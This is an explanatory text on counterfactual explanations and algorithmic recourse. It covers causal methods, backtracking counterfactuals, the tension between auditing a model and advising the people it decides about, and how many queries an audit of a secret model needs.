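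The trial cannot show which model is right because each participant either takes the course or does not. It shows the distribution of outcomes in each group, but not how a member of one group would have done in the other. In one model the course raises everyone's outcome by the same amount, and in the other it reverses their order, so that the people who were doing best end up doing worst.

The original example has three variables. X₁ is 0 or 1, and X₂ either copies X₁ or is 0, at random. A background factor U₃ takes each whole number from 0 to K with equal probability. If X₁ and X₂ differ, X₃ equals X₂ when U₃ is 0 and X₁ otherwise. If X₁ and X₂ are equal, X₃ is U₃ in the first model and K − U₃ in the second. U₃ and K − U₃ have the same distribution, so no data can distinguish the models. For someone observed with the values (1, 0, 0), U₃ must be 0. If X₁ had been 0, X₃ would have been 0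 in the first model and K in the second.

Karimi and colleagues concluded that, without the true equations, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse unless the features a person acts on have no descendants. Even the true equations may not be enough. For somebody with the values (1, 0, 1), either model restricts U₃ only to values greater than 0, so the value X₃ would have had if X₁ had been 0 remains uncertain.

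A lender could sensibly ignore the far-fetched possibility that a course reverses everybody's position. But the data fit both models equally well, so the lender would be relying on general knowledge of how courses work. More ordinary errors are also a problem, because a minimal intervention brings the person only just to the threshold. If the loan applicant gets her $10,000 raise but saves 29 per cent of it instead of 30, her score is $224,500, and the lender refuses her.

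### Averaging over equations and over people

Karimi and colleagues offered two ways to give advice that will probably work but is not guaranteed to. Both require the causal graph and assume that no hidden factor influences more than one feature.

One method averages over many possible equations. It assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus random variation that follows a bell curve, and it represents uncertainty about that function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. In the loan case, the method would replace the fixed 30 per cent saving rule with a family of saving curves that fit the data. Each curve implies a somewhat different background factor for the applicant and a different balance after a raise. The method then looks for the action that requires the least effort among those for which the expected score is at least 0.5 + γ × (the standard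 deviation of the score), where 0.5 is the threshold and γ sets the safety margin.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates what the action would do on average for people who resemble the applicant in every feature that the action cannot affect. This requires only the distribution of each feature given its causes, which one can learn from ordinary records.

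However, the method ignores part of what is known about the applicant. Suppose U averages zero and varies symmetrically, as it did in the simulated loan data. A typical person with salary s then has a balance of 0.3s and a score of 2.5s, which reaches $225,000 at a salary of $90,000. The method would tell the applicant to seek a $15,000 raise for an even chance of approval, although $10,000 is enough because she has $2,500 more in her account than is typical for her salary. Someone who saves less than average would be told to seek too small a raise, and the lender might refuse her again.

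The researchers tested both methods on a simulated loan model with seven features, including education, income, savings and loan size. They had written the equations, so they could check whether each recommendation would have worked. The table gives the results for three kinds of lending model. Cost, reported only for the logistic regression, is the average size of the recommended change as a percentage of the features' ranges.

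| Basis of the recommendation | Worked, logistic regression | Cost | Worked, neural network | Worked, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 100% |
| One set of fitted linear equations | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 94% |
| One set of fitted flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 92% |
| Average over equations (Gaussian process) | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 100% |

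With the logistic regression, the fitted linear equations led to actions almost as large as the ones needed, yet four out of five failed, as one would expect when the advice aims exactly at the threshold. Some of the improvement from averaging therefore probably comes from the safety margin, which the single sets of equations lacked. The success rate fell when the researchers reduced the margin, especially for the method based on similar people.

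That method did best in a smaller simulation where its weaker assumptions mattered because the noise was not additive. It succeeded in every case, compared with 95 per cent for the Gaussian process and 70 per cent for the single set of flexible equations.

### What stays the same until the next application

The two methods also treat the background factors, U, differently. A counterfactual quantity keeps one individual's factors as they were, while an interventional quantity averages over people whose factors vary. Karimi and colleagues suggested the counterfactual quantity where U mostly describes the person, and the interventional one where U also includes circumstances that may change before she applies again.

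Plečko and colleagues argued that interventional quantities are generally not enough. In their example, a lender approves anyone who has at least three of four yes-or-no features. The third feature can be present only if the first is, and then it is present half the time. An applicant who has none of the four is advised to acquire the first and the fourth. If one intervenes on these two and then considers only cases in which the second and third are still absent, the probability of approval is 0. The counterfactual probability is ½, because acquiring the first feature gives the applicant an even chance of gaining the third.

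This is a good reason not to hold a consequence of the action fixed, but it does not count against the method based on similar people. That method fixes only what the action cannot affect, here the second feature, so it also gives ½. The loan applicant, who needs a $10,000 raise by one calculation and $15,000 by the other, illustrates the difference better.

The more important argument from Plečko and colleagues is that recourse takes time, and that in the meantime some background factors persist while others change. They describe students who fail an exam and can attend office hours before retaking it two weeks later. The score is

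attendance + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where attendance is 1 or 0, the other three vary independently around an average of 0, and the pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend scored 0. If all her background factors stay fixed, attending will raise her score to 1 and she will certainly pass. But only her ability is likely to be the same in two weeks. If stress and sleep take new values at random, her score will still be 1 on average, so her chance of passing is one half.

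New circumstances can also help a student. One who scored −1.5 would reach only −0.5 by attending if nothing else changed. But her poor result was probably due in part to a bad fortnight, and with her stress and sleep redrawn she has about a 29 per cent chance of passing.

Plečko and colleagues describe persistence with a number τ, which measures how closely a person's rank among comparable people after the action matches her rank before it. At τ = 1 she keeps her rank, and at τ = 0 her earlier rank does not affect her later one. In the loan case, an applicant with τ = 1 remains $2,500 ahead of a typical saver and needs a $10,000 raise. With τ = 0 she becomes a typical saver and needs a $15,000 raise for an even chance. Intermediate values of τ give raises between these amounts.

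Ordinary records are not enough to estimate τ, because they contain each person only once. A lender could estimate it from people who were refused, acted on its advice and applied again. If their circumstances had hardly changed, the second application would show the counterfactual almost directly, which no experiment on separate groups can do. Without such data, one has to assume that circumstances have the same distribution after the action as before. This assumption fails if, for example, students are more anxious the second time they sit an exam.

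### When the causal graph is in doubt

All these methods take the causal graph as given. One can learn from records of many people which features are correlated, and which correlations disappear among people who are alike in other respects, but several graphs can fit the same pattern. These graphs form a Markov equivalence class and may differ in the direction of an arrow.

With only salary and balance in the data, the correlation between them is consistent with a causal arrow in either direction. If savings produced salaries, the $10,000 raise would leave the balance at $25,000 and the score at $210,000, but common sense rules this out. Common sense is less help in an example from Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*. A mortgage applicant has both savings and debt, and the data do not show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The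 smallest sufficient change under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt requires a slightly larger change but works under either graph.

Such an action does not always exist. Suppose the applicant can change only her savings, the lender's model looks only at debt, and the causal arrow between savings and debt could point either way. If it points from debt to savings, changing her savings will not change the decision. No action can then work under both graphs, even if saving more would in fact reduce her debt.

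Li and colleagues therefore tested two methods. Worst-case recourse looks for the action that takes the least effort among those that work under every candidate graph. Graph-weighted recourse weights each graph and accepts an action if the graphs under which it works make up at least a chosen share of the total weight. Both methods use Gaussian processes to model the equations in each graph.

The weighted method finds actions for more people, but those actions may be less likely to work. In simulations with a chain of 20 features and 20 candidate graphs, the worst-case method found actions for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of these would have worked. When the weighted method required success under only 80 per cent of the weight, it found actions for 436 people, but only 184 would have worked. An action could fail under four of the graphs, and the true graph might be one of them. All 436 actions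 had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so passing that check was poor evidence that an action would work in the simulated world.

On simulated loan data, the weighted method sometimes did much better than the worst-case method. When the researchers used eight candidate graphs and did not let applicants change their savings directly, the worst-case method found actions for only 19 of 1,000 people, of which 17 would have worked. The weighted method, with a requirement of 50 per cent, found actions for 202 people, of which 186 would have worked. Outside a simulation, nobody can check which of these situations they are in. The results also depend on the weights. In a test on 500 people, replacing equal weights with weights that favoured an over-optimistic graph increased recommendations from 205 to 258 but reduced the number that worked from 162 to 38. The researchers chose that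 graph to be misleading, so this result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting each action with the share of the weight under which it works and the graphs under which it fails. The true graph was among the candidates in all their tests, but a real lender could not assume this.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

The counterfactuals so far follow Pearl in overriding the equation for whatever is supposed to be different and leaving the past unchanged. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops the alternative. If laws and background conditions together determine everything that happens, then something could have been different only if the laws or the conditions had been different. An interventional counterfactual changes a law and keeps the conditions, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the laws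 and attributes the difference to different conditions.

They illustrate the contrast with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot? On the interventional reading, perhaps his rifle jammed, but the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies. On the backtracking reading, the riflemen always obey the captain and the captain always obeys the court, so the court gave no order, nobody shot and the prisoner is alive.

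The same happens with the loan. On the interventional reading, if the applicant had had $30,000 in the bank, her salary would still have been $75,000. On the backtracking reading, the higher balance needs an explanation that fits the saving equation. Her other savings could have been $7,500 instead of $2,500, with her salary still at $75,000, or her salary could have been about $91,700, or both could have been somewhat higher. Choosing among these explanations requires a measure of how readily each background factor could have been different, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call the backtracking conditional. Different measures can give different answers, as different distances can for nearest counterfactuals.

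This suggests explaining the refusal by the most likely way an approval would have come about. Suppose the applicant's salary could easily have differed by about $10,000 and her other savings by about $2,500, both following bell curves. The most likely route to approval is then a salary of $83,000 and $1,000 more in other savings, which together give a balance of $28,400 and a score of exactly $225,000. The result describes an applicant who might well have existed, but it is not a guide to what this applicant should do, since the difference may lie in her past.

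Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider interventional counterfactuals right for recourse, where a person acts and the effects follow. They propose backtracking for diagnosing or understanding a decision, and perhaps for contesting it. Ordinary usage seems to follow a similar division. In experiments that Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues reported in 2013, people mostly did not backtrack when asked about the effects of a supposed event, but were more likely to when asked about its causes.

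The nearest counterfactual of Wachter and colleagues fits neither reading. A raise to $100,000 would not leave the applicant's balance unchanged at $25,000. Under the saving equation, the applicant could have that salary and balance only if their other savings had been $7,500 lower at the same time, which would be an odd coincidence. When the features are independent, though, the nearest counterfactual can also be the most likely one, as when it is used to find recording errors.

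*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that backtracking arises in an account based on Lewis's closest worlds if the closest state is allowed to have different background conditions. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) presents a backtracking method for high-dimensional data that uses neural networks as the causal equations. The method includes some existing methods for counterfactual explanations as a special case.

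Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge, because it depends only on which feature values the background factors produce, not on which features cause which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give three models in which X and Y always have the same value: X causes Y, Y causes X, or a background factor causes both. All three give the same backtracking counterfactuals, but a person who wants to change Y by changing X will succeed only in the first.

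## Two purposes: examining the model and advising the person

A model trained to predict uses any feature that improves its predictions, whether or not that feature causes the target. König and colleagues give the example of a car insurer whose model estimates risk from whether the owner is the driver, which affects the risk directly, and whether the car is a minivan. Owning a minivan doesn't improve a person's driving, but defensive drivers tend to own minivans. The insurer cannot observe defensive driving, so its model uses the minivan as a sign of it.

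*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020), which inspired the example, discusses a discount for drivers who have taken a driving course. The course may cause lower risk by teaching people to drive more safely, or it may only be a sign of lower risk, like the minivan, because it attracts people who were already careful. The insurer's model could be identical in either case.

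In the minivan case, suppose that half of all drivers are careful and cost the insurer $300 a year in claims, while the others cost $800. Four in five careful drivers own a minivan, but only one in five of the others do. Minivan owners then cost $400 on average, and owners of other cars cost $700. Lending the car to other people adds $300, whoever owns it. The insurer offers its standard rate if the predicted cost is at most $800.

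A careless driver owns a hatchback and lends it to her brother. The model predicts a cost of $700 + $300 = $1,000, so the insurer refuses her the standard rate. She could lower the prediction to $700 if she either bought a minivan or stopped lending the car. Her true expected cost is $1,100. Buying the minivan would not change it, but it would fall to $800 if she stopped lending the car.

Both counterfactuals are true of the model. An auditor needs the one about the minivan, because it shows that the insurer charges people according to a fact that has no effect on their driving. But it is poor advice, because if everybody bought a minivan, the average cost of a minivan owner would rise to $550, and a model retrained on the new data would predict $850 for this driver and refuse her again.

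### The argument for separate outputs

König and colleagues generalise from this case in a short section called "The two tales of algorithmic recourse". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An auditor needs to know what the model does, so an audit explanation must be as faithful to the model as possible.
2. Advice must satisfy constraints that come from outside the model.
3. Imposing those constraints removes information about the model.
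4. Therefore auditing and advising need separate outputs.

Auditors want to know whether a model meets standards such as fairness, and how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data. The inputs they try need not be realistic. For example, an auditor can lower an applicant's age by ten years in the input and see how the score changes. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that if a model's training allowed it to respond to physically impossible combinations of features, an explanation of the model may, and perhaps must, include them too.

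Advice has to fit facts that cannot be learned by studying the model. It must not suggest changing age, ethnicity or height, and it must account for how changing one feature affects others. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, give the example of a borrower who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and could move to a better-paid job, income is the more useful feature to mention.

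The insurance case supports the premise about lost information, which is the least obvious one. Suppose a second insurer's model ignores the type of car and predicts $550 for everyone, plus $300 for lending. This insurer also refuses the careless driver, at $850, and would accept her if she stopped lending the car. Both insurers would give her the same good advice, so no reader could tell from it which model uses the type of car.

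Advice about what to change may leave out the most important reason for a decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. She would have got it if she had been either five to ten years younger or had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. They stipulate that age weighed most in the decision. A bank that offers only advice will tell her about the debt and the income, but not that it refused her mainly for being close to retirement. Barocas and colleagues have the same worry about race, because someone who hears only about the features that are easiest to change may conclude that the outcome was under her control.

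Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, mention a simplified model built on records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In that model, race was often among the features whose change would reverse a person's risk category. A rule against recommending impossible changes would remove all of those counterfactuals.

The conclusion needs some qualification. The premises show that a list filtered for advice cannot serve as an audit. They do not show that the two outputs must have nothing in common, and "if only you drove the car, you would get the standard rate" belongs in both. An insurer could also hand over every counterfactual it found, with a note on each about whether the driver could make the change and whether it would reduce her risk. But someone would still have to work out those notes from knowledge of the world,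 and the list might be far too long for the driver to use. In practice, then, the two outputs differ in most respects:

| | Audit explanation | Recourse recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | An inspector, a developer, or an affected person who wants to check the model | A person who wants a different decision in future |
| Object of faithfulness | The model | The process in the world that the person's actions will set off |
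| Admissible features | Any that the model uses, including race and age | Those the person can change; for König and colleagues, only where the change also improves the target |
| Role of causal knowledge | Not needed to describe how the model responds to inputs | Needed to predict what an action will lead to |
| Number of counterfactuals | Enough to reveal the dependences that matter, which may be many | A few that suit the person |
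| What counts as failure | A dependence stays hidden, or the explanation reports one that does not exist | The person acts and is refused again, or is accepted with no improvement in the target |

### Can one form serve every aim?

Wachter and colleagues meant one form of statement to help people understand a decision, contest it and change future ones. They recognized part of the difficulty with this, which is that a single counterfactual may show that a decision rests on correct data that the person cannot change, even though she could change other data. They therefore proposed giving several diverse counterfactuals.

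This would help the 65-year-old, who might then hear about both her age and her debts. It would help the careless driver less. She would learn that she could get the standard rate by switching to a minivan or by no longer lending her car, but not that only one of these changes would make her a better risk. An auditor could also miss the feature they are worried about, because methods such as DiCE choose counterfactuals that are far apart, and even a very varied set can leave that feature out.

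The case for a shared form is stronger when the file may contain mistakes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, propose a letter that lists the changes that would bring a favourable outcome. It tells the person to appeal if she already meets the listed conditions, and otherwise gives her a deadline for making the changes. One counterfactual then serves both purposes, but only because the letter adds instructions for each. This would work less well for a complaint of discrimination because, as Huang and Grote point out, the features that matter for contesting a decision tend to be ones that people cannot easily change.

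Wachter and colleagues are therefore right that the same form of sentence can serve every aim. But which sentences to give depends on the aim, and a method that picks the nearest counterfactual, or a diverse set of near ones, does not take the aim into account.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would choose the counterfactuals that reveal the core reasons for a decision, but the bank would need a way to identify those reasons. In their loan case, the age counterfactual is the nearest and also changes the most influential feature, but which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance measure chosen. They acknowledge that similarity has no single objective measure, and that counterfactual methods may be the wrong tool for separating core reasons from peripheral ones. An auditor can avoid the problem by looking at many counterfactuals and asking about particular features.

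### Withholding a change that would work

The insurer knows that buying a minivan would get the careless driver the standard rate, yet König and colleagues would have it recommend something else. This looks like deception, or at least like deciding for her what is good for her. Barocas and colleagues call this problem "paternalism in the name of autonomy". Explanations are supposed to give people back some control, but whoever selects the content must first make assumptions about what those people need.

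König and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that recommending gaming is bad both for the insurer and for people who want advice that will last. They would give an audit explanation to anyone who asks, but attach a guarantee only to advice that improves the target. The driver could then find out about the minivan and buy one if she liked, but the insurer would not promise to honour the change.

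This answers the charge of deception only if the insurer presents its advice as advice. If the driver asks why it refused her and hears only that she should stop lending the car, she will have a false picture of the decision. She also can't be expected to request an audit explanation if she doesn't know there is more to learn. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh hold that people should always receive an explanation aimed at understanding, along with advice labeled as a recommendation. That seems the better rule for the driver, but it has a drawback for the insurer. The approach of König and colleagues lets the model keep using the minivan, which makes its predictions more accurate, but it relies on people not acting on that information, which becomes less safe to assume as the audit explanation circulates more widely.

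Sullivan and Verreault-Julien do not think advice should exclude gaming for the user's sake, because an option that gets her something she values is a real option. They say there may be good reasons to prevent gaming, but that these concern other people's interests. Their argument is persuasive for a single decision but less so for insurance, which the driver has to renew every year. It is also unclear whether a borrower benefits from gaming her way to a loan she cannot repay.

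For Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, the answer depends on whether the feature ought to count. They mention African-American job-seekers who change their names so that employers take their CVs seriously. A name has no bearing on how well someone will do the job, so by the definition used here this is gaming. But the model that rewards the change is blatantly unfair, and they think the manipulation may be justified. König and colleagues' rule would exclude such a change from the advice, which is a strong reason to give the applicant the audit explanation too.

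Advice can also mislead people about who is at fault. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials, in breach of safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but it is absurd to offer it when they are owed an explanation. The comparison is fair to a lender only if its model is also defective, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes lies with the applicant. But an applicant who has received only advice cannot judge whether the model is defective or the responsibility is hers.

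### When the two purposes converge

König and colleagues add that audit and advice converge if the model can predict accurately from causes alone. Suppose the insurer could measure how carefully people drive, perhaps with a device in the car. The minivan would then add nothing to the prediction, so the model would not need it. It would predict the careless driver's true expected cost of $1,100. She could reduce this to $800 by keeping the car to herself, or to $600 by driving carefully and still lending it. Each change that alters the prediction would now alter her true expected cost by the same amount, so the insurer would have no reason to withhold any of them from her. König and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations try to observe causes rather than signs.

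However, this convergence removes only the conflict over gaming, not the other differences between the two outputs. Age may well be a cause of repayment, for instance because income drops at retirement. An audit would then still have to report that the lender uses age, and advice would still have to leave it out. Advice would also still have to account for causes that affect each other, as the loan applicant's salary affects her savings.

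### Why recourse matters

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people are owed advice as well as a truthful audit explanation of the model, because people make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after her family. Refusing the loan upsets the entire plan. To show how far the effects of one decision can spread, they cite a study of people in New Jersey who had lost their driving licences, in which 42 per cent also lost their jobs and 45 per cent of those could not find another.

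Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which delivers a benefit across a range of possible circumstances, not just the actual ones. Friendship is an example, because a friend favours you now and would still do so if things went badly. On this account, recourse is the assurance that one could get an unfavourable decision reversed in many different situations. People who have it can make plans without constant fear that a single refusal will ruin them. This argument rests on the benefits of recourse, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also offer one based on human dignity. In the Kantian tradition, dignity depends on the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life, and people cannot exercise that capacity if they have no idea what would lead to a different decision.

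This account explains the constraints on advice. The steps in a plan must still work when the person finishes them, so the minivan is a poor basis for a plan even though the counterfactual about it is true. But explanations that nobody can act on also help with planning because, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note, it is useful to know which possibilities are closed. The 65-year-old who learns that her age decided the matter can stop paying off debts to get this bank's approval and try another bank.

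One objection to recourse is that it puts the burden on individuals, and those who need it most have the least time and money to pursue it. It might be better to make their lives less precarious in the first place. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano see no need to choose between the two. They also point out that recourse already exists but is unequally distributed, since the wealthy can pay a lawyer to deal with a parking ticket and the well-connected can call in favours to get a job. This is a good reply to anyone who would abandon recourse altogether, but it does not show that people without lawyers or connections will receive a lender's advice or be able to follow it.

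### Recommendations and real options

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien think recourse is not a kind of explanation. "If you were younger, you would have got the loan" explains a decision without offering recourse, and advice about debt can offer recourse without revealing the main reason for the refusal. They compare recourse to systems that recommend films or news, which have to select a few useful items from a very long list. Such a system may also explain its suggestions, but the explanation is separate from the suggestion. In the survey by Karimi and colleagues, by contrast, a person has recourse only if she receives both an explanation of the refusal and a recommendation. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "recourse", since both accounts distinguish explanations from recommendations.

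If recourse is recommendation, the developer needs a standard for good recommendations other than how well they help people understand the model. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien take theirs from the capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen. It judges how well off people are by their capabilities, which are what they are really free to do or be, rather than by their resources or what they actually do. Someone who could cycle to work but takes the bus has the capability to cycle. Two people with the same resources can have different capabilities, because illness, discrimination or where they live may prevent one of them from doing as much with those resources.

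By this standard, a good recommendation must be one that the person is really free to carry out, as well as causally possible. More education might get a woman a loan, and a causal model might treat it as possible, but she may not see it as an option if her community would disapprove. A lender rarely knows such things about an applicant, so Sullivan and Verreault-Julien recommend offering several options that differ in how long they take and what resources they require. The applicant needs this variety so that she can use at least one option, whereas an auditor wants variety in order to see more of the model. Too many options may overwhelm the applicant.

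Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry that people will blame themselves for not following an extremely demanding recommendation, such as risky surgery for an aspiring pilot with poor eyesight. They would still tell him about the surgery, but warn him that it is probably not worth pursuing. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien reply to the general worry that a lender seldom knows enough to judge what is too hard for someone, and that leaving out an option may lead her to believe she can't do something when she could. Including the option with a warning is a reasonable compromise, provided that the warning doesn't discourage people who could manage the change.

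*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that recourse usually begins after somebody has fixed the target, such as credit, admission or employment. An applicant who needs a car to get to work can learn several ways to qualify for a loan, but the lender's advice does not consider whether borrowing is the right way for her to get there.

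## What an audit explanation must meet

An auditor uses a counterfactual as evidence about a model. "The lender would have approved the applicant if she had $30,000 in the bank" is a claim about a single input. Whether the auditor can infer anything about other inputs, applicants or features depends on how the counterfactual was found and what was left out.

The model must return the stated output when given the counterfactual input. An auditor can check this with one query. The check is useful even when nobody intends to deceive, because a search that stops early can produce an input that falls just short of the decision threshold.

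A claim that the counterfactual is the nearest one needs a proof, or at least a proven limit on how much nearer another could be. If the $30,000 balance is the nearest approved input by L1 distance in dollars, the lender refuses every input less than $5,000 away from the applicant's own, in any combination of salary and balance. Nearness also guarantees that every change in the counterfactual is needed for approval. If the model still approved the applicant with one change undone, that input would be nearer. This is why Wachter and colleagues could argue that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that her treatment depends on race. The guarantee holds for L1 and Euclidean distance but not for L∞, under which a nearest counterfactual can include unnecessary changes.

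Nearness is harder to certify for some models than for others. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that fast algorithms exist for a single linear classifier or decision tree, but none is known for neural networks or for ensembles of models. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer within a factor of 2ⁿ of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' objective, for a network of n neurons with yes-or-no inputs. They think a reasonably good counterfactual is enough for many purposes, but that some types of model may be unsuitable where people need exact ones. Auditing probably requires exact ones, although solvers like MACE can still certify nearness for small networks.

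The auditor must also examine enough cases. If a feature changes the decision in 1 per cent of cases, an auditor who picks cases at random needs 299 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where the feature matters, because the chance of missing all such cases is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05.

An audit should not exclude a feature on the grounds that people cannot change it. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used DiCE to explain a model of census data, sometimes letting every feature change and sometimes only the non-sensitive ones. A developer might have good reasons to impose the same restriction when the explanations are meant for recourse, but a company might also impose it to hide the role of sensitive features. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted explanations changed fewer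 features on average than the unrestricted ones. Restricted explanations can therefore look as good as unrestricted ones, or better, so an auditor cannot tell from their quality that features were left out.

Unrealistic inputs belong in an audit, provided they are marked as unrealistic. In the published law-school experiment, the search with plain Euclidean distance changed race for all five students when race could take any value, but only for the two Black students when it had to be 0 or 1. The unrestricted search gave better evidence for an auditor because it showed that the network responded to race in all five cases, even though impossible values such as 0.3 and −1.0 would be useless to a student.

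The marking matters because the model's behaviour at such points may never affect anyone. With race restricted to valid values, the same search returned a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. The network's response to impossible grades is at most a warning about how it might treat unusual applicants.

### What one counterfactual reveals about a linear model

Suppose a model with three features approves an input if its score, 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 0x₃ − 25, is at least 0. An auditor who cannot see the weights enters (0, 0, 7), and the model refuses it. The score is −25, so a counterfactual has to raise it by 25.

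A change δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) reaches the boundary if 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = 25. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ is at most 5 times the length of δ, where 5 = √(3² + 4²) is the length of the weight vector. The length of δ is therefore at least 5, and it equals 5 only if δ points in the same direction as the weights. This gives δ = (3, 4, 0), so the Euclidean nearest counterfactual is (3, 4, 7).

From this one answer the auditor can work out the whole model and predict every decision. The first two features changed in the ratio 3 to 4, so the model uses both, with weights in that ratio. The third stayed at 7, so its weight is zero. The boundary passes through (3, 4, 7) at right angles to the change, so it is the set of points where 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 25. The same method works for the loan model. The nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance in dollars raised the salary by about $960 and the balance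 by about $4,810, a ratio of about 1 to 5, which matches the weights in the lender's formula.

With L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual instead changes only x₂. A unit of x₂ adds 4 to the score and a unit of x₁ adds only 3, so the smallest change that adds the required 25 is to raise x₂ by 25 / 4 = 6.25. This gives (0, 6.25, 7), at a distance of 6.25, compared with 7 for (3, 4, 7). The counterfactual is true and provably the nearest, but it leaves both x₁, which the model uses, and x₃, which the model ignores, unchanged.

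Explaining more cases would not help, because the weights are the same everywhere and the L1 search changes only x₂ whichever refused input it starts from. If the lender ought not to use x₁, these explanations would not reveal that the model uses it. The short explanations that make L1 attractive for a lay reader can therefore mislead an auditor, who should use Euclidean distance or ask separately for a counterfactual that changes only the suspect feature, which here is about (8.33, 0, 7).

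The Euclidean result applies only when the features can take any value and the auditor knows that the model is linear. A neural network's boundary can curve, so one counterfactual gives the boundary's direction only near one point. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so even the Euclidean nearest counterfactual often changes a single feature.

### How many queries an audit takes

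*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses this property of linear models in a theory of auditing. In its set-up, a company keeps its model secret but answers queries. The auditor submits an input, receives the decision and an explanation, and then either submits another or gives a verdict. The auditor knows the type of model but not its parameters, and assumes that the answers are truthful.

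The auditor must decide whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature. A pair of inputs that differ only in that feature, such as two loan applications identical except for postcode, is "responsive" if the model decides them differently. The model is sensitive to the feature if at least one responsive pair exists. A successful auditor always answers "no" if there are no responsive pairs, and answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if more than a share ε of all such pairs are responsive. There is no guarantee for smaller, nonzero shares, because any limited number of queries can miss a rare dependence.

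An auditor who receives only decisions can test random pairs until one is responsive. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to (1/ε) log(1/δ). If ε is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, the auditor again needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries. With a linear model and Euclidean counterfactuals, one query is enough for a certain verdict.

Yadav and colleagues compared counterfactuals with anchors. An anchor is a box around the input within which the model always, or nearly always, makes the same decision. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose balance is above some threshold, and an auditor learns that an applicant with $40,000 is approved. An anchor might add that everyone with between $40,000 and $90,000 is approved too, which the auditor could already have inferred. A counterfactual would show where the threshold is. In the worst case, every anchor is this uninformative, and the audit takes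 about as many queries as it would without explanations, a number that grows in proportion to the number of features.

Yadav and colleagues also describe a strategy for any finite set of candidate models. The auditor keeps a list of the candidates consistent with every answer so far, and chooses the query whose least informative answer would rule out the most candidates. The audit ends when all the remaining candidates would lead to the same verdict. For example, if the last two have weights (3, 4, 0) and (1, 4, 0), both use the first feature, so the auditor doesn't need to know which is the real one. An audit can therefore be shorter than a full reconstruction of the model.

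Average results in the experiments were much better than the worst cases. On census data, an auditor with typical anchors needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate a linear model's weights. For decision trees, the explanation was the path of tests that led to the decision. The auditor needed an average of 11 queries for a census tree with 188 nodes, compared with 248 for random testing. For a credit tree with 1,030 nodes, the averages were 54 and 905.

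The single-query result is a strong argument for using counterfactuals in audits, but it also means that an audit would reveal a company's secret model, which the company may not want. Yadav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim about a model without revealing the model.

### Comparing groups

An auditor may also want to know whether some groups find it harder than others to reverse a refusal. One way to check is to compare the groups' average distance to the nearest counterfactual. Suppose the lender refuses half of the applicants in each of two groups, and the refused applicants fall short of the threshold by an average of $10,000 in the first group and $40,000 in the second. By L1 distance in dollars, their nearest counterfactuals require an average of $2,000 and $8,000 more in the bank. The refusal rates are equal, but refused applicants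 in the second group need on average four times as much extra savings to reverse the decision.

Such a gap does not prove that the lender treats the groups differently. The lender uses one formula for everyone, and the gap may come entirely from differences in savings. The comparison also depends on how distance is measured.

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) presents AReS, a method meant to show decision makers such differences before they put a model into use. AReS summarises the counterfactuals for a whole population in a short list of rules, limited to 20 in the experiments. Each rule names a group, such as foreign workers, a situation that some of its members are in, and a change that would reverse the decision for them. The algorithm looks for a list that covers many refused people with changes that work and are as small and easy as possible.

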